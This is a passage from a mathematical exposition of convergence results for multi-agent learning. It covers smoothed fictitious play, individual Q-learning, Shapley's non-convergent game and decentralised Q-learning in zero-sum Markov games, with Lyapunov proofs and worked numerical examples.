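The two terms in the middle are the players' expected payoffs when they play $p_1$ and $p_2$, which add up to zero in a zero-sum game. Since the smoothed best response is unique, $V$ equals zero only when $p_1 = b_1$ and $p_2 = b_2$, which is the definition of a Nash distribution. Elsewhere, $V$ is the total smoothed payoff the players would gain if each switched from the strategy the other expects to their own smoothed best response.

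To find how fast $V$ changes, start with $W(q_1)$. A small change in $q_1$ also shifts the best response $b_1$, but this shift has no first-order effect on $W$, because $b_1$ is already at the maximum. $W(q_1)$ therefore changes at the rate $b_1\cdot dq_1/dt$. Since $dq_1/dt = R_1(b_2 - p_2) = R_1b_2 - q_1$, and similarly for player 2,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl[W(q_1)+W(q_2)\bigr] = b_1\cdot R_1b_2 + b_2\cdot R_2b_1 - b_1\cdot q_1 - b_2\cdot q_2.$$

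The first two terms cancel because the game is zero-sum.

For the entropy terms, note that $p_1$ moves straight towards $b_1$. Entropy is concave, so it lies below its tangents, and $H(b_1) \le H(p_1) + dH(p_1)/dt$. Rearranging gives

$$-\tau\frac{dH(p_1)}{dt} \le \tau H(p_1) - \tau H(b_1).$$

Adding everything up,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -\bigl[b_1\cdot q_1 + \tau H(b_1)\bigr] - \bigl[b_2\cdot q_2 + \tau H(b_2)\bigr] + \tau H(p_1) + \tau H(p_2) = -V,$$

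because the two brackets are $W(q_1)$ and $W(q_2)$. $V$ therefore falls at least as fast as $e^{-t}$, at every positive temperature.

In matching pennies at $\tau = 1$, suppose player 1 believes that player 2 plays heads with probability 3/4, while player 2 believes that player 1 plays heads with probability 1/2. Then $V$ is 0.25 and falling at a rate of 0.51, about twice the guaranteed rate. After five units of time, $V$ will be below 0.002.

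In *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (2004), Hofbauer and Hopkins use this function with a general smoothing term in place of entropy. They prove that $V$ falls until play reaches a Nash distribution, and their calculation implies, by the same use of concavity, that it falls at a rate of at least $V$. They also show that $V$ is strictly convex in the two beliefs. It can therefore be zero at only one point, so a zero-sum game has a single Nash distribution at each temperature. According to Ozdaglar and colleagues, Harris used the zero-temperature version of $V$ in 1998 to prove that exact fictitious play converges in zero-sum games.

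### From belief learners to payoff learners

For payoff learners, $V$ has the same formula but uses their actual values $q_1$ and $q_2$, which need not match any belief. In the limiting equations, these values still follow $dq_1/dt = R_1b_2 - q_1$, and the analyst's beliefs still move towards $b_1$ and $b_2$. The calculation of $dV/dt$ is therefore unchanged, and $dV/dt \le -V$ holds whether or not the values are belief-based.

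The match matters for the lower bound. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two players' mismatches, the bound becomes

$$V \ge p_1\cdot e_1 + p_2\cdot e_2,$$

which can be negative. For example, if both players of matching pennies value both actions at −1 and the beliefs are uniform, then $V = -2$. While there is a mismatch, a low $V$ does not show that play is near equilibrium. As the mismatch dies away, the lower bound goes to zero, and so does the upper bound of $V(0)e^{-t}$. $V$ has to go to zero between them, and so do the gains from switching to a smoothed best response. The players' strategies then converge to the Nash distribution.

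Sayin and colleagues handle the mismatch differently, by adding its square to a Lyapunov function. This function also works when the payoff matrices are not exactly zero-sum, which they need for games with several states.

These calculations are for the differential equation, but the players learn in noisy rounds. Ozdaglar and colleagues warn that convergence of the equation does not generally imply convergence of the rounds. For example, a point that moves clockwise around a circle with one resting place always ends up there if left alone. But if noise nudges it even slightly past the resting place, it goes around again. A Lyapunov function rules this out because it falls as the point moves, so it could not return to its starting value after a full circle.

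Sayin and colleagues use a general result from earlier work by Benaïm. Under this result, the learning process approaches, with probability one, the set where the Lyapunov function is zero, provided that the step sizes meet the standard conditions, the values stay bounded, the average movement depends smoothly on the current state, and the late noise and remaining errors become negligible.

### The identical-interest case

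When both players receive the same payoff, the expected payoffs no longer cancel, so the proof for zero-sum games fails. But the players now have a common quantity to increase. Write $R$ for player 1's payoff matrix, so that player 2's is its transpose, and define

$$U = p_1\cdot Rp_2 + \tau H(p_1) + \tau H(p_2).$$

This is the common payoff if both players act as the other expects, plus the two entropy bonuses. Holding $p_2$ fixed, $U$ is player 1's smoothed payoff plus a constant. It is concave in $p_1$ and highest at $b_1$. As $p_1$ moves towards $b_1$, the concave function rises at a rate no less than the whole remaining gain,

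$$G_1 = W(q_1) - p_1\cdot q_1 - \tau H(p_1).$$

The movement of $p_2$ similarly raises $U$ at a rate of at least player 2's gain $G_2$, so

$$\frac{dU}{dt} \ge G_1 + G_2 \ge 0,$$

with equality only at a Nash distribution. $U$ cannot rise forever, because payoffs and entropies are bounded, so play approaches the set of Nash distributions. For payoff learners, the mismatch adds an error to this rate, but the error decays like $e^{-t}$ and can change $U$ by only a finite total amount.

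A game may have several Nash distributions, and the proof does not determine which one the players reach. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.25$ the game has three Nash distributions, in which both players choose the first action 98, 50 or 2 per cent of the time. If each player starts out believing that the other will choose the first action with probability 0.6, $U$ rises from 0.86 to 1.01 as they approach the 98 per cent distribution. At the 50 per cent distribution, $U$ is only 0.85.

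Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that, at low temperatures, any Nash distribution near an isolated fully mixed equilibrium of an identical-interest game is unstable. Players converge to the coin-tossing Nash distribution only from exceptional starting points, such as beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4. But once the temperature reaches 0.5, it is the only Nash distribution left.

### The Leslie and Collins theorem

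Leslie and Collins proved in 2005 that if both players use individual Q-learning in a two-player zero-sum or identical-interest game, their strategies converge with probability one to a Nash distribution. Ozdaglar and colleagues' restatement of the theorem adds that each player's values converge to the expected payoffs against the opponent's strategy in that distribution. The theorem assumes that the values stay bounded, and capping the steps at 1 ensures this. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that without the division by the action's probability, convergence is not guaranteed, even in zero-sum games.

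For identical-interest games, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) adds the condition that the game has only countably many equilibria. With a condition of this kind, play that converges to a set of resting points must converge to a single point in it. If the resting points formed a continuous curve, play could approach the curve and then drift along it.

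Hofbauer and Hopkins extend both Lyapunov arguments to games that become zero-sum or identical-interest after rescaling. Rescaling means multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's move. Neither change affects which of a player's actions is best. The earlier variant of matching pennies, in which player 1 wins 7 for matching on heads, is not zero-sum, but multiplying player 2's payoffs by 2.5 and adding suitable amounts makes it so. The Lyapunov function then weights player 2's gain 2.5 times as heavily as player 1's. Almost all games with two actions per player are rescaled versions of a zero-sum or identical-interest game.

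Hofbauer and Hopkins also prove a converse for mixed equilibria. If a game has an isolated equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, and the corresponding Nash distribution is stable for every admissible smoothing term and arbitrarily small temperatures, then the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. In any other game with such an equilibrium, at least one smoothing term makes the Nash distribution unstable. It may still be stable when the smoothing term is entropy, and they cite examples by Ellison and Fudenberg in which stability depends on the choice of smoothing.

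### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game in which fictitious play never converges. The game is rock-paper-scissors, except that a loss has a payoff of 0, the same as a tie.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both players have this payoff matrix, and the only equilibrium is still for both to choose uniformly. But their interests are no longer completely opposed, since a tie is bad for both.

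Suppose player 1 is playing scissors and player 2 is playing paper. Player 1 wins every round until player 2 has seen enough scissors to switch to rock. Player 2 then wins until player 1 switches to paper, player 2 later switches to scissors, and so on. After six switches, they are back to scissors against paper. Each switch takes longer than the last because the player has more old observations to outweigh. In a steady pattern, each stretch between switches is 1.47 times as long as the one before, so each full cycle takes about ten times as long as the previous one. Whenever a player switches, its belief puts about 41 per cent on each of two moves and 19 per cent on the third, so beliefs never approach one third each.

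In Shapley's game, smoothing stabilizes the uniform strategies only if the temperature $\tau$ is above 1/6. Small deviations from them grow at a rate of $1/(6\tau) - 1$ under smoothed fictitious play, so at $\tau = 0.1$ nearby play moves away from the uniform Nash distribution. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the same calculation gives a rate of −1 at every temperature. Individual Q-learning has the same threshold in Shapley's game as smoothed fictitious play because its values match a belief there too. The match therefore extends the belief learners' failure to converge to the payoff learners, as it does their convergence in zero-sum games.

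*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for smoothed best responses in general. With less smoothing, the resting point is closer to a Nash equilibrium, but play is less stable and cycles more. The paper's title links stability to whether an equilibrium is good for the players as a group. The equilibrium of Shapley's game is not, because it pays each player 1/3 on average, while both would average 1/2 if player 1 always played rock and player 2 tossed a coin between paper and scissors.

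### Players who learn at different speeds

Leslie and Collins also studied players who learn at different rates. Their 2005 paper extends individual Q-learning to such players, and the extension converges in some games where individual Q-learning does not. In their earlier work on multiple timescales, such players converge in Shapley's game, in a matching pennies game with any number of players, and in two-player zero-sum and identical-interest games.

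Shapley's game shows why learning speed matters. Suppose player 1 learns fast enough to always respond to player 2's current strategy. If player 2 plays rock slightly too often, player 1 plays more paper, and player 2 slowly moves away from rock towards scissors, so the deviation shrinks. When both learn at the same speed, player 1 responds late, and each player ends up responding to a strategy that the other has already started to abandon.

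The difference in speed has to be large when the temperature is low. At $\tau = 0.1$, the uniform Nash distribution becomes stable only if one player learns more than about 12 times as fast as the other. If the slower player's steps shrink faster than the other player's, the ratio of the speeds grows until it passes any such threshold.

Sayin and colleagues object that if players learn at different speeds, they must somehow coordinate on who learns faster. This is a problem for payoff-based learners, who may not know they have an opponent. Action values match a belief about the opponent at any learning speed, so different speeds affect only how the beliefs change over time.

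### Why no such rule works in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no rule in a large class can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. Even if a cleverer rule in this class avoided Shapley's cycles without requiring different speeds, it would still fail to reach equilibrium in some game. The rules are uncoupled, meaning that a player's adjustment may depend on the player's own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. The theorem covers smooth differential equations in which the current strategies alone determine how strategies change. Hart and Mas-Colell consider games with a single equilibrium, and require nearby play to return to it at an exponential rate.

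One version of the proof uses a three-player game by James Jordan. Each player has two actions. Player 1 earns 1 for choosing a different action from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action half the time.

If player 3's reward changes slightly, player 1 must play its first action with some other probability $y$ near one half to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two players' equilibrium strategies stay the same. If the rule converges, player 1's strategy must stay fixed at this new equilibrium. Under an uncoupled rule, player 1 doesn't know player 3's payoffs, so its strategy must also stay fixed when the players use these same strategies in the original game. Since this holds for every $y$ near one half, small changes in player 1's own strategy don't affect its speed when the others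 play half and half. The same is true of the other two players.

Stability would require a player's speed of adjustment to respond to that player's own strategy. Near an equilibrium, a matrix describes how each player's speed responds to each player's strategy. Its diagonal entries are the players' responses to their own strategies, which are all zero here. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues sum to zero. If the equilibrium were stable in the required sense, all the eigenvalues would have negative real parts and their sum would be negative. Therefore, no uncoupled rule in the class can converge in every game close to Jordan's.

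Better beliefs would not help, because the theorem holds even when players know one another's current strategies exactly, which is more than fictitious play or matching values can provide. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that players who know the current strategies and their own payoffs have enough information to be in equilibrium if they are rational, but that this information does not guarantee they will reach it.

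The theorem also helps explain why convergence proofs concentrate on special classes of games. In a zero-sum or identical-interest game, a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's, so a rule that uses only a player's own payoffs can still be suited to both. (The theorem is about exact Nash equilibria, so it does not directly rule out a smoothed rule that reaches a Nash distribution in every game. For smoothed fictitious play at low temperatures, Shapley's game does.)

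### Convergence proofs without beliefs

Is the belief-based case really the tractable one? Several convergence proofs make no use of it.

For zero-sum games there is a short proof based on regret. Suppose each player's average payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of what its best single action would have earned against the opponent's average strategy. Writing $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ for the average strategies and adding the two players' conditions gives

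$$\max_\pi \pi\cdot R_1\bar p_2 + \max_\sigma \sigma\cdot R_2\bar p_1 \le 2\varepsilon,$$

because their actual payoffs cancel. The left-hand side is the total that the two players could gain by deviating from $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$. Neither could gain more than $2\varepsilon$ alone, so the average strategies form a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Ozdaglar and colleagues call this result a folklore theorem. It allows any no-regret rule, including rules whose internal scores match no belief. But it concerns only the averages, and the strategies in use may keep circling.

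Other procedures avoid the Hart and Mas-Colell theorem by using randomness and memory. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled players can find Nash equilibria by searching for them. When a game has an equilibrium in pure actions, players can reach such an equilibrium with probability one by experimenting at random and remembering the last two rounds.

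Foster and Young's regret testing (2006) uses only a player's own payoffs. A player keeps the same mixed strategy for many rounds and occasionally tries other actions. If one of them did clearly better, the player draws a new strategy at random. With suitable settings, play is close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time in any finite two-player game. The rule doesn't use beliefs, but the players' payoff averages roughly match a belief about the opponent during each long stretch because the opponent's strategy stays fixed.

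In *Learning to Best Reply*, Possnig (2023) has each player estimate its action values using only a window of recent rounds. The window grows slowly enough that strategies hardly change within it. Under technical conditions, the estimates become as good as if the player had sampled its opponents' current strategies. Like the decay of the mismatch, this result holds without any restriction on the type of game.

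At high temperatures, convergence can be proved without using beliefs. If two runs of the limiting equation for individual Q-learning have values a distance $d$ apart, softmax makes their strategies differ by at most $d/(2\tau)$. The payoff matrices multiply this difference by at most some factor $L$, so the payoffs towards which the two runs are moving differ by at most $Ld/(2\tau)$. If $\tau$ is greater than $L/2$, this is less than $d$, and the runs get closer together. A run that starts at a Nash distribution stays there, so every other run must converge to it.

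This high-temperature argument covers every two-player game. In Shapley's game $L$ is 1, so the argument guarantees convergence at temperatures above 0.5. In matching pennies $L$ is 2, so it guarantees convergence only above 1, while the Lyapunov function proves convergence at every positive temperature. In zero-sum and identical-interest games, the Lyapunov proofs cover low-temperature cases that the high-temperature argument cannot.

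Recent work studies similar effects in larger systems, often using the Q-learning dynamics, an equation for the players' strategies. *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023) notes that the resting points of these dynamics are Nash distributions, and uses the distance between games to obtain approximate convergence beyond strictly competitive games. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) simulates players on random networks and records the lowest temperature at which all 50 runs converge. Denser networks need substantially higher temperatures, while learning on sparse networks can converge at low temperatures even with many players.

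Many multi-agent programs also keep the temperature fixed when they train softmax players against one another, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) cites earlier work by Leonardos and Piliouras showing that the amount of exploration can change which equilibria are stable.

In the coordination game with payoffs of 1 and 0, a high temperature can reduce the players' average payoff. Here $L$ is 1, so convergence is certain at temperatures above 0.5, but the players converge to choosing each action with equal probability and earn 0.5 a round on average. At a temperature of 0.25, the high-temperature argument no longer applies, but the identical-interest proof does, and the players can settle on one action and earn about 0.96.

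## Games with several states, where the payoffs behind the belief keep changing

The proof that payoff-based values come to match a belief assumes that the payoff matrix is fixed. In a game with several states, an action also affects which state comes next, so its value includes future payoffs. The players have to estimate those payoffs, and the matrix that turns beliefs into action values changes whenever their estimates change.

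### Markov games

A Markov game, or stochastic game, has a finite set of states. In state $s$, the player chooses action $a$ and the opponent chooses action $b$. The player then receives $R_s(a,b)$, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by a discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. Each player tries to maximize their expected discounted sum of payoffs.

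For example, suppose that whenever both players in matching pennies show heads, the next round is a bonus round in which player 2 pays player 1 two units, whatever either player does. The game then returns to the ordinary state. Let $\gamma = 0.5$.

A stationary strategy is a mixed strategy for each state that ignores how the players got there. When both players use stationary strategies, the value function $v(s)$ gives a player's expected discounted sum from state $s$ onwards. The global Q-function adds the discounted future to the payoff of each pair of actions, and the local Q-function averages it over the opponent's strategy $\sigma_s$:

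$$Q_s(a,b) = R_s(a,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s'), \qquad q_s(a) = \sum_b Q_s(a,b)\,\sigma_s(b).$$

For each state $s$, the matrix $Q_s$ serves as the payoff matrix of a one-round game, called the stage game. The local Q-function $q_s$ lists the action values in that state. These values are belief-based if $q_s = Q_s p$ for some mixed strategy $p$ of the opponent.

At the equilibrium of the bonus game, the ordinary state is worth 0.37 to player 1 and the bonus round 2.18. Player 1's stage game in the ordinary state is therefore:

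| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 2.09 | −0.82 |
| **Tails** | −0.82 | 1.18 |

Player 2 now shows heads only 41 per cent of the time, because two heads lead to the bonus round.

The values depend on the stage games, which in turn depend on the values. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe how Lloyd Shapley, who introduced stochastic games in 1953, solved this problem for two-player zero-sum games. His method starts with any values, builds the stage games from them, and replaces each state's value with the minimax value of its stage game, which is the most a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. It then repeats these steps with the new values, and each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Starting from zero in the bonus game, the value of the ordinary state goes through 0, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.33 as it approaches 0.37.

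Learners cannot run this calculation, because it requires them to know the game and to assume that the opponent plays perfectly. They estimate the values during play, and a change in an estimate can undo a match between action values and a belief. Suppose player 1 starts with every estimate at zero. The ordinary state's stage game is then matching pennies, and action values of 0 and 0 match a belief that player 2 shows heads half the time. If player 1's estimate for the bonus round rises to 2, the entry for two heads rises from 1 to 2. Under a belief $x$ in heads, heads is now worth $3x-1$ and tails $1-2x$. Heads is worth 0 only if $x$ is 1/3, and tails only if $x$ is 1/2, so the action values no longer match any belief, although neither they nor the opponent's play has changed.

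### A belief learner with a changing matrix

A belief learner avoids this problem because it multiplies its current matrix by its current belief, which keeps its action values belief-based in every round, even when the matrix changes. It still faces another obstacle to convergence. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020) overcame that obstacle in *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, before the work on payoff learners.

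In two-timescale fictitious play, each player keeps, for every state $s$, a belief about the opponent and an estimate $Q_s$ of its own payoff matrix. It plays a best response in the current stage game and updates its belief there with step $\alpha$, as in ordinary fictitious play. With a smaller step $\beta$, it moves every entry of the current state's matrix towards the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. A state's value is the estimated payoff of the player's best action there against its belief. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ goes to zero, so the beliefs eventually adjust as if the matrices were fixed.

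The obstacle is that the players' estimated stage games need not be zero-sum, even when the true game is. Suppose some state has the payoffs of matching pennies, and each player believes that the other shows heads three quarters of the time. Player 1 expects to earn 0.5 by showing heads, and player 2 expects to earn 0.5 by showing tails. Their estimates add up to 1, although their actual payoffs always add up to 0, and part of this excess carries over to the estimated payoffs in any state that leads there. Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play may cycle forever, as in Shapley's game.

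Earlier procedures avoided the problem by giving both players a common estimate of future payoffs. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar let the estimates disagree and proved that the disagreement disappears. Let $z$ be the largest absolute entry of $Q_1 + Q_2^{\mathsf T}$, the sum of the two players' matrices for a state (with the second transposed so that the entries line up). This imbalance is zero exactly when the stage game is zero-sum. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the players' best expected payoffs against their beliefs, their Lyapunov function is

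$$\bigl[h_1 + h_2 - \lambda z\bigr]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is any number between 1 and $1/\gamma$. In a zero-sum game, $h_1+h_2$ falls to zero. In general it changes at a rate of at most $-(h_1+h_2)+z$, so it falls whenever it is above $z$, and the function ignores what it does once it is below $\lambda z$.

The players' value estimates for a state therefore end up adding to at most $\lambda z$, and a simpler argument shows that they never add to less than $-z$. The immediate payoffs cancel, so the next imbalance moves towards a value at most $\gamma\lambda$ times the largest current imbalance. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1.5$, this factor is 0.75. The imbalances keep shrinking, so every stage game becomes zero-sum in the limit. If the game visits every state infinitely often, the beliefs then converge to a stationary equilibrium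 with probability one.

The cancellation makes the argument sensitive to departures from zero-sum payoffs. If the true payoffs add up to as much as $d$ instead of 0, the error in $Q$ is guaranteed only to be at most $d(1+\gamma)/(\gamma(1-\gamma)^2)$, which is $12d$ at a discount factor of 0.5. Players who don't initially know their payoffs or the transition probabilities can learn their matrices from experience, but they need to explore at random. They then get within a distance of equilibrium proportional to the probability of exploring.

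### Decentralised Q-learning, line by line

The payoff learner's version is decentralised Q-learning, which Sayin and colleagues introduced in 2021. A player sees only the current state and its own payoffs. For each state it keeps its action values $q_s$, an estimate $v(s)$ of the state's value, and a count of visits. Each round has five lines:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Return to the previous state, and move the value of the action taken there towards the payoff it earned plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the current state. The step is $\alpha$ divided by the action's probability, capped at 1.
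3. Add one to the count of visits to the current state.
4. Compute the smoothed best response $\pi$ to the current state's action values, and draw an action from it.
5. Receive the payoff, and move the current state's value estimate towards $\pi\cdot q_s$, the payoff the player expects from its own strategy, with a smaller step $\beta$.

If the player took action $a$ in state $s$, received $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, the two updates are

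$$q_s(a) \leftarrow q_s(a) + \min\Bigl\{1,\frac{\alpha}{\pi(a)}\Bigr\}\bigl(r + \gamma v(s') - q_s(a)\bigr), \qquad v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \beta\bigl(\pi\cdot q_s - v(s)\bigr).$$

The player has to wait a round to update an action's value because it does not know which state the action leads to until it gets there. The step sizes and the temperature in each state depend on how often the player has visited that state.

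In the bonus game, suppose player 1 values both actions in the ordinary state at 0, values the bonus round at 2, and uses $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and a temperature of 1. Both players show heads. Player 1 earns 1 and enters the bonus round, so it moves its value for heads towards $1 + 0.5\times 2 = 2$. Because it chose heads with probability 0.5, its step size is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, and its value for heads rises to 0.4. On its next visit to the ordinary state, it shows heads with probability 0.60 and expects to earn $0.60\times 0.4 = 0.24$. Its value for the state then rises by only $0.01\times 0.24 = 0.0024$.

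In a game with five states and three actions per player, the payoff learner stores 15 action values, 5 state values and 5 counts. A belief learner would store 45 matrix entries and 15 probabilities as well as its counts. The payoff learner never computes the matrix $Q_s$, but an analyst can reconstruct it from the payoff function, the transition probabilities and the player's estimates $v$. On average, $r + \gamma v(s')$ equals the entry of $Q_s$ for the two actions chosen. Within a state, the rule is therefore individual Q-learning with $Q_s$ as the payoff matrix.

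### Three difficulties for a payoff learner

Sayin and colleagues list three difficulties, and a learner with a single fixed payoff matrix would face only one of them.

Dividing by the action's probability makes the action values within a state move at the same expected rate, but some states are still visited more often than others. A rarely visited state's action values stay fixed between visits while the value estimates of more frequently visited states keep changing. The action values, which are meant to be fast, can then lag behind the value estimates, which are meant to be slow. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ of the slow step to the fast step must therefore go to zero both when the two steps have the same visit count and when the slow step's state has had only a fixed fraction as many visits as the fast step's. Steps of $c^{-\rho_\alpha}$ and $c^{-\rho_\beta}$ after $c$ visits achieve this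 if $0.5 < \rho_\alpha < \rho_\beta \le 1$ and the players visit all states at comparable frequencies.

As with belief learners, the stage games may not be zero-sum, because each player updates its state values from its own action values and nothing ensures that the two players' estimates sum to zero.

Finally, the action values may not match any belief. In a one-state game, this mismatch decays whatever the players do. In a game with several states, the implicit matrix changes and can create new mismatch, as in the bonus game.

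### How slow value updates remove the mismatch

The calculation for one-state games needs only one extra term. Take a single state, and let the analyst's belief $p$ follow the opponent's mixed strategies there with the same steps as the action values. If $Q_k$ is the implicit matrix at the state's $k$-th visit and $e_k = q_k - Q_kp_k$ is the mismatch, then

$$e_{k+1} = (1-\alpha_k)e_k + \alpha_k\omega_k - (Q_{k+1}-Q_k)\,p_{k+1}.$$

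The first two terms are the ones from one-state games. The last term is the mismatch that the moving matrix creates.

Suppose, ignoring the noise, that no entry of the matrix changes by more than $\delta$ between visits. Then no entry of the mismatch can stay above $\delta/\alpha$, because at that level each visit removes as much mismatch as the change in the matrix can add. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 0.1. If the matrix changes ten times more slowly, the limit is 0.01.

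The matrix changes only when the value estimates do, so $\delta$ is at most proportional to $\beta$ as long as the players return to the state often enough. The remaining mismatch is therefore at most proportional to $\beta/\alpha$, and it vanishes because this ratio goes to zero. The ratio can fall slowly. With the steps that Sayin and colleagues used in their simulations, $\alpha = c^{-0.9}$ and $\beta = 1/c$, it is 0.5 after a thousand visits and 0.25 after a million. In practice the matrix may change much less than this limit allows, because the value estimates also change less as they settle.

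Some other algorithms keep the environment stationary by having the players fix their strategies for a phase and change them only at agreed times. Sayin and colleagues object that this requires coordination. Slow value updates don't require players to agree on phases, because each player only has to revise its estimates of future payoffs more slowly than its estimates of its actions' values.

### The combined Lyapunov function

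With the matrices treated as fixed, the proof has to show where the action values in one state end up, whether or not the stage game is zero-sum. As before, let $W(q)$ be the best smoothed payoff available to a player with values $q$, so that it includes the entropy bonus. For two players with $n_1$ and $n_2$ actions, the function is

$$V = \bigl[W(q_1) + W(q_2) - \lambda\zeta\bigr]_+ + |e_1|^2 + |e_2|^2, \qquad \zeta = z + \tau\log(n_1n_2).$$

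The first part is the belief learner's capped function with smoothed values, and $\zeta$ allows for both the imbalance and the entropy bonuses. The second part is the squared length of the two mismatches.

Writing $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the smoothed best responses, the limiting equations give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl[W(q_1)+W(q_2)\bigr] = -\bigl[W(q_1)+W(q_2)\bigr] + b_1\cdot(Q_1+Q_2^{\mathsf T})\,b_2 + \tau H(b_1) + \tau H(b_2).$$

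The last three terms add up to at most $\zeta$, so the sum of smoothed values falls whenever it is above $\zeta$. Because $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the sum is still falling when it reaches $\lambda\zeta$, so it drops below that level and stays there. The squared mismatches shrink at the rate $e^{-2t}$, as in a one-state game. Both parts of $V$ go to zero independently of each other.

In a one-state zero-sum game, the Lyapunov function was zero only at a Nash distribution. Here $V=0$ means only that the players' smoothed values add up to at most $\lambda\zeta$ and that their action values are belief-based. No Lyapunov function could guarantee convergence to equilibrium here, because the matrices are arbitrary at this stage of the proof and could be those of Shapley's game.

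### Where the proof uses the match

The rest of the proof concerns the slow value estimates. Each player moves its estimate for a state towards $\pi\cdot q$, so Sayin and colleagues need to bound the sum of the two players' targets.

The upper bound comes from the capped part of $V$ alone. Expected payoffs are no larger than smoothed payoffs, so the targets eventually add up to at most $\lambda\zeta$ plus a vanishing error. This step would hold even if the action values matched no belief.

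The lower bound does need the match, as it did in one-state games. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the analyst's beliefs about the two players, the same argument now gives:

$$W(q_1)+W(q_2) \ge p_1\cdot q_1 + p_2\cdot q_2 = p_1\cdot(Q_1+Q_2^{\mathsf T})\,p_2 + p_1\cdot e_1 + p_2\cdot e_2.$$

The term with the two matrices is at least $-z$, and the last two terms go to zero as the mismatch does. Removing the entropy bonuses lowers the bound by at most $\tau\log(n_1n_2)$.

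Together, the two bounds keep the sum of the targets within $\lambda\zeta$ of zero, apart from vanishing errors. The imbalance $z$ is at most $\gamma$ times the largest sum of the players' value estimates in any state. These sums therefore shrink repeatedly by a factor of about $\lambda\gamma$, until only an amount due to the temperature remains.

Even when the stage games are nearly zero-sum, the players might agree on the wrong values, and the match is needed again to rule this out. Once $q_1$ is close to $Q_1p_2$, player 1's best action value is close to its best payoff against an actual strategy, $p_2$. No strategy of player 2 can hold player 1 below its minimax value, so player 1's best action value is at least that high, up to a vanishing error. The same is true of player 2, whose minimax value is nearly the negative of player 1's. If two numbers are at least $m$ and $-m$ and add up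 to about zero, they must be close to $m$ and $-m$. Each player's target is therefore close to its minimax value.

The slow updates then approximate Shapley's calculation with a small error, although neither player solves a stage game. This argument would fail for action values that no opponent strategy could produce, because the largest of them could be below the minimax value, as when both actions in matching pennies have a value of −1.

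### What the theorem guarantees

Sayin and colleagues prove their main theorem under two sets of assumptions, both in addition to the step-size conditions. The final temperature is $\epsilon$, and $\xi$ is the maximum of $\log(n_1n_2)$ over all states.

| | Temperature stays positive | Temperature falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Temperature after $c$ visits** | falls to $\epsilon > 0$ | falls no faster than a constant divided by $\log c$ |
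| **Players can reach any state from any other** | under at least one sequence of actions | under every sequence of actions |
| **State values end up** | within $\epsilon\,\xi\,g(\gamma)$ of the equilibrium values | at the equilibrium values |

A state counts as reached if play gets there with positive probability within a fixed number of rounds. The bonus game meets only the weaker form of this condition, because players who never both show heads never reach the bonus round. At a positive temperature, they both show heads now and then. If the temperature falls to zero, the theorem no longer covers this game, but it would still cover it if every pair of actions had a small chance of leading to the bonus round.

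The factor in the error bound is

$$g(\gamma) = \frac{2+\lambda-\lambda\gamma}{(1-\lambda\gamma)(1-\gamma)}.$$

The players never use $\lambda$, so the analyst can let it approach 1, and $g(\gamma)$ then approaches $(3-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)^2$. At a discount factor of 0.6 this is 15. With three actions each, $\xi = \log 9 \approx 2.197$, and a final temperature of 0.0002 gives a bound of

$$0.0002 \times 2.197 \times 15 \approx 0.0066.$$

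If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, values can be as large as 2.5, so this guarantee is tight. But at a final temperature of 0.1, the bound is 3.3, which is larger than any value in the game. The guarantee is also weaker when players are more patient. Raising the discount factor to 0.9 multiplies the bound by 14.

The theorem also guarantees that the weighted averages of each player's smoothed best responses, which are the analyst's beliefs, converge to a near or exact equilibrium under the same two sets of assumptions. In the example above, neither player could gain more than about 0.05 by departing from these averages. The guarantee does not cover the strategies the players are using at a given moment.

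A corollary covers an opponent that does not use the same rule. If the opponent's strategy converges to a stationary one that gives every action positive probability, the learner's values converge to those of a best response. At a positive temperature, they again come close to those values, and the bound now depends only on the learner's own number of actions, which halves it to 0.0033 in the example. The proof treats the opponent's moves as random events in the environment and adds a dummy opponent with one action.

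Sayin and colleagues call this property rationality, and contrast their rule with minimax Q-learning, an older algorithm that learns the matrices and always plays the safest strategy. Against an opponent who shows heads 90 per cent of the time in matching pennies, the safest strategy earns an average of 0, while a learner that adapts can earn close to 0.8.

### The simulations with 5 and 20 states

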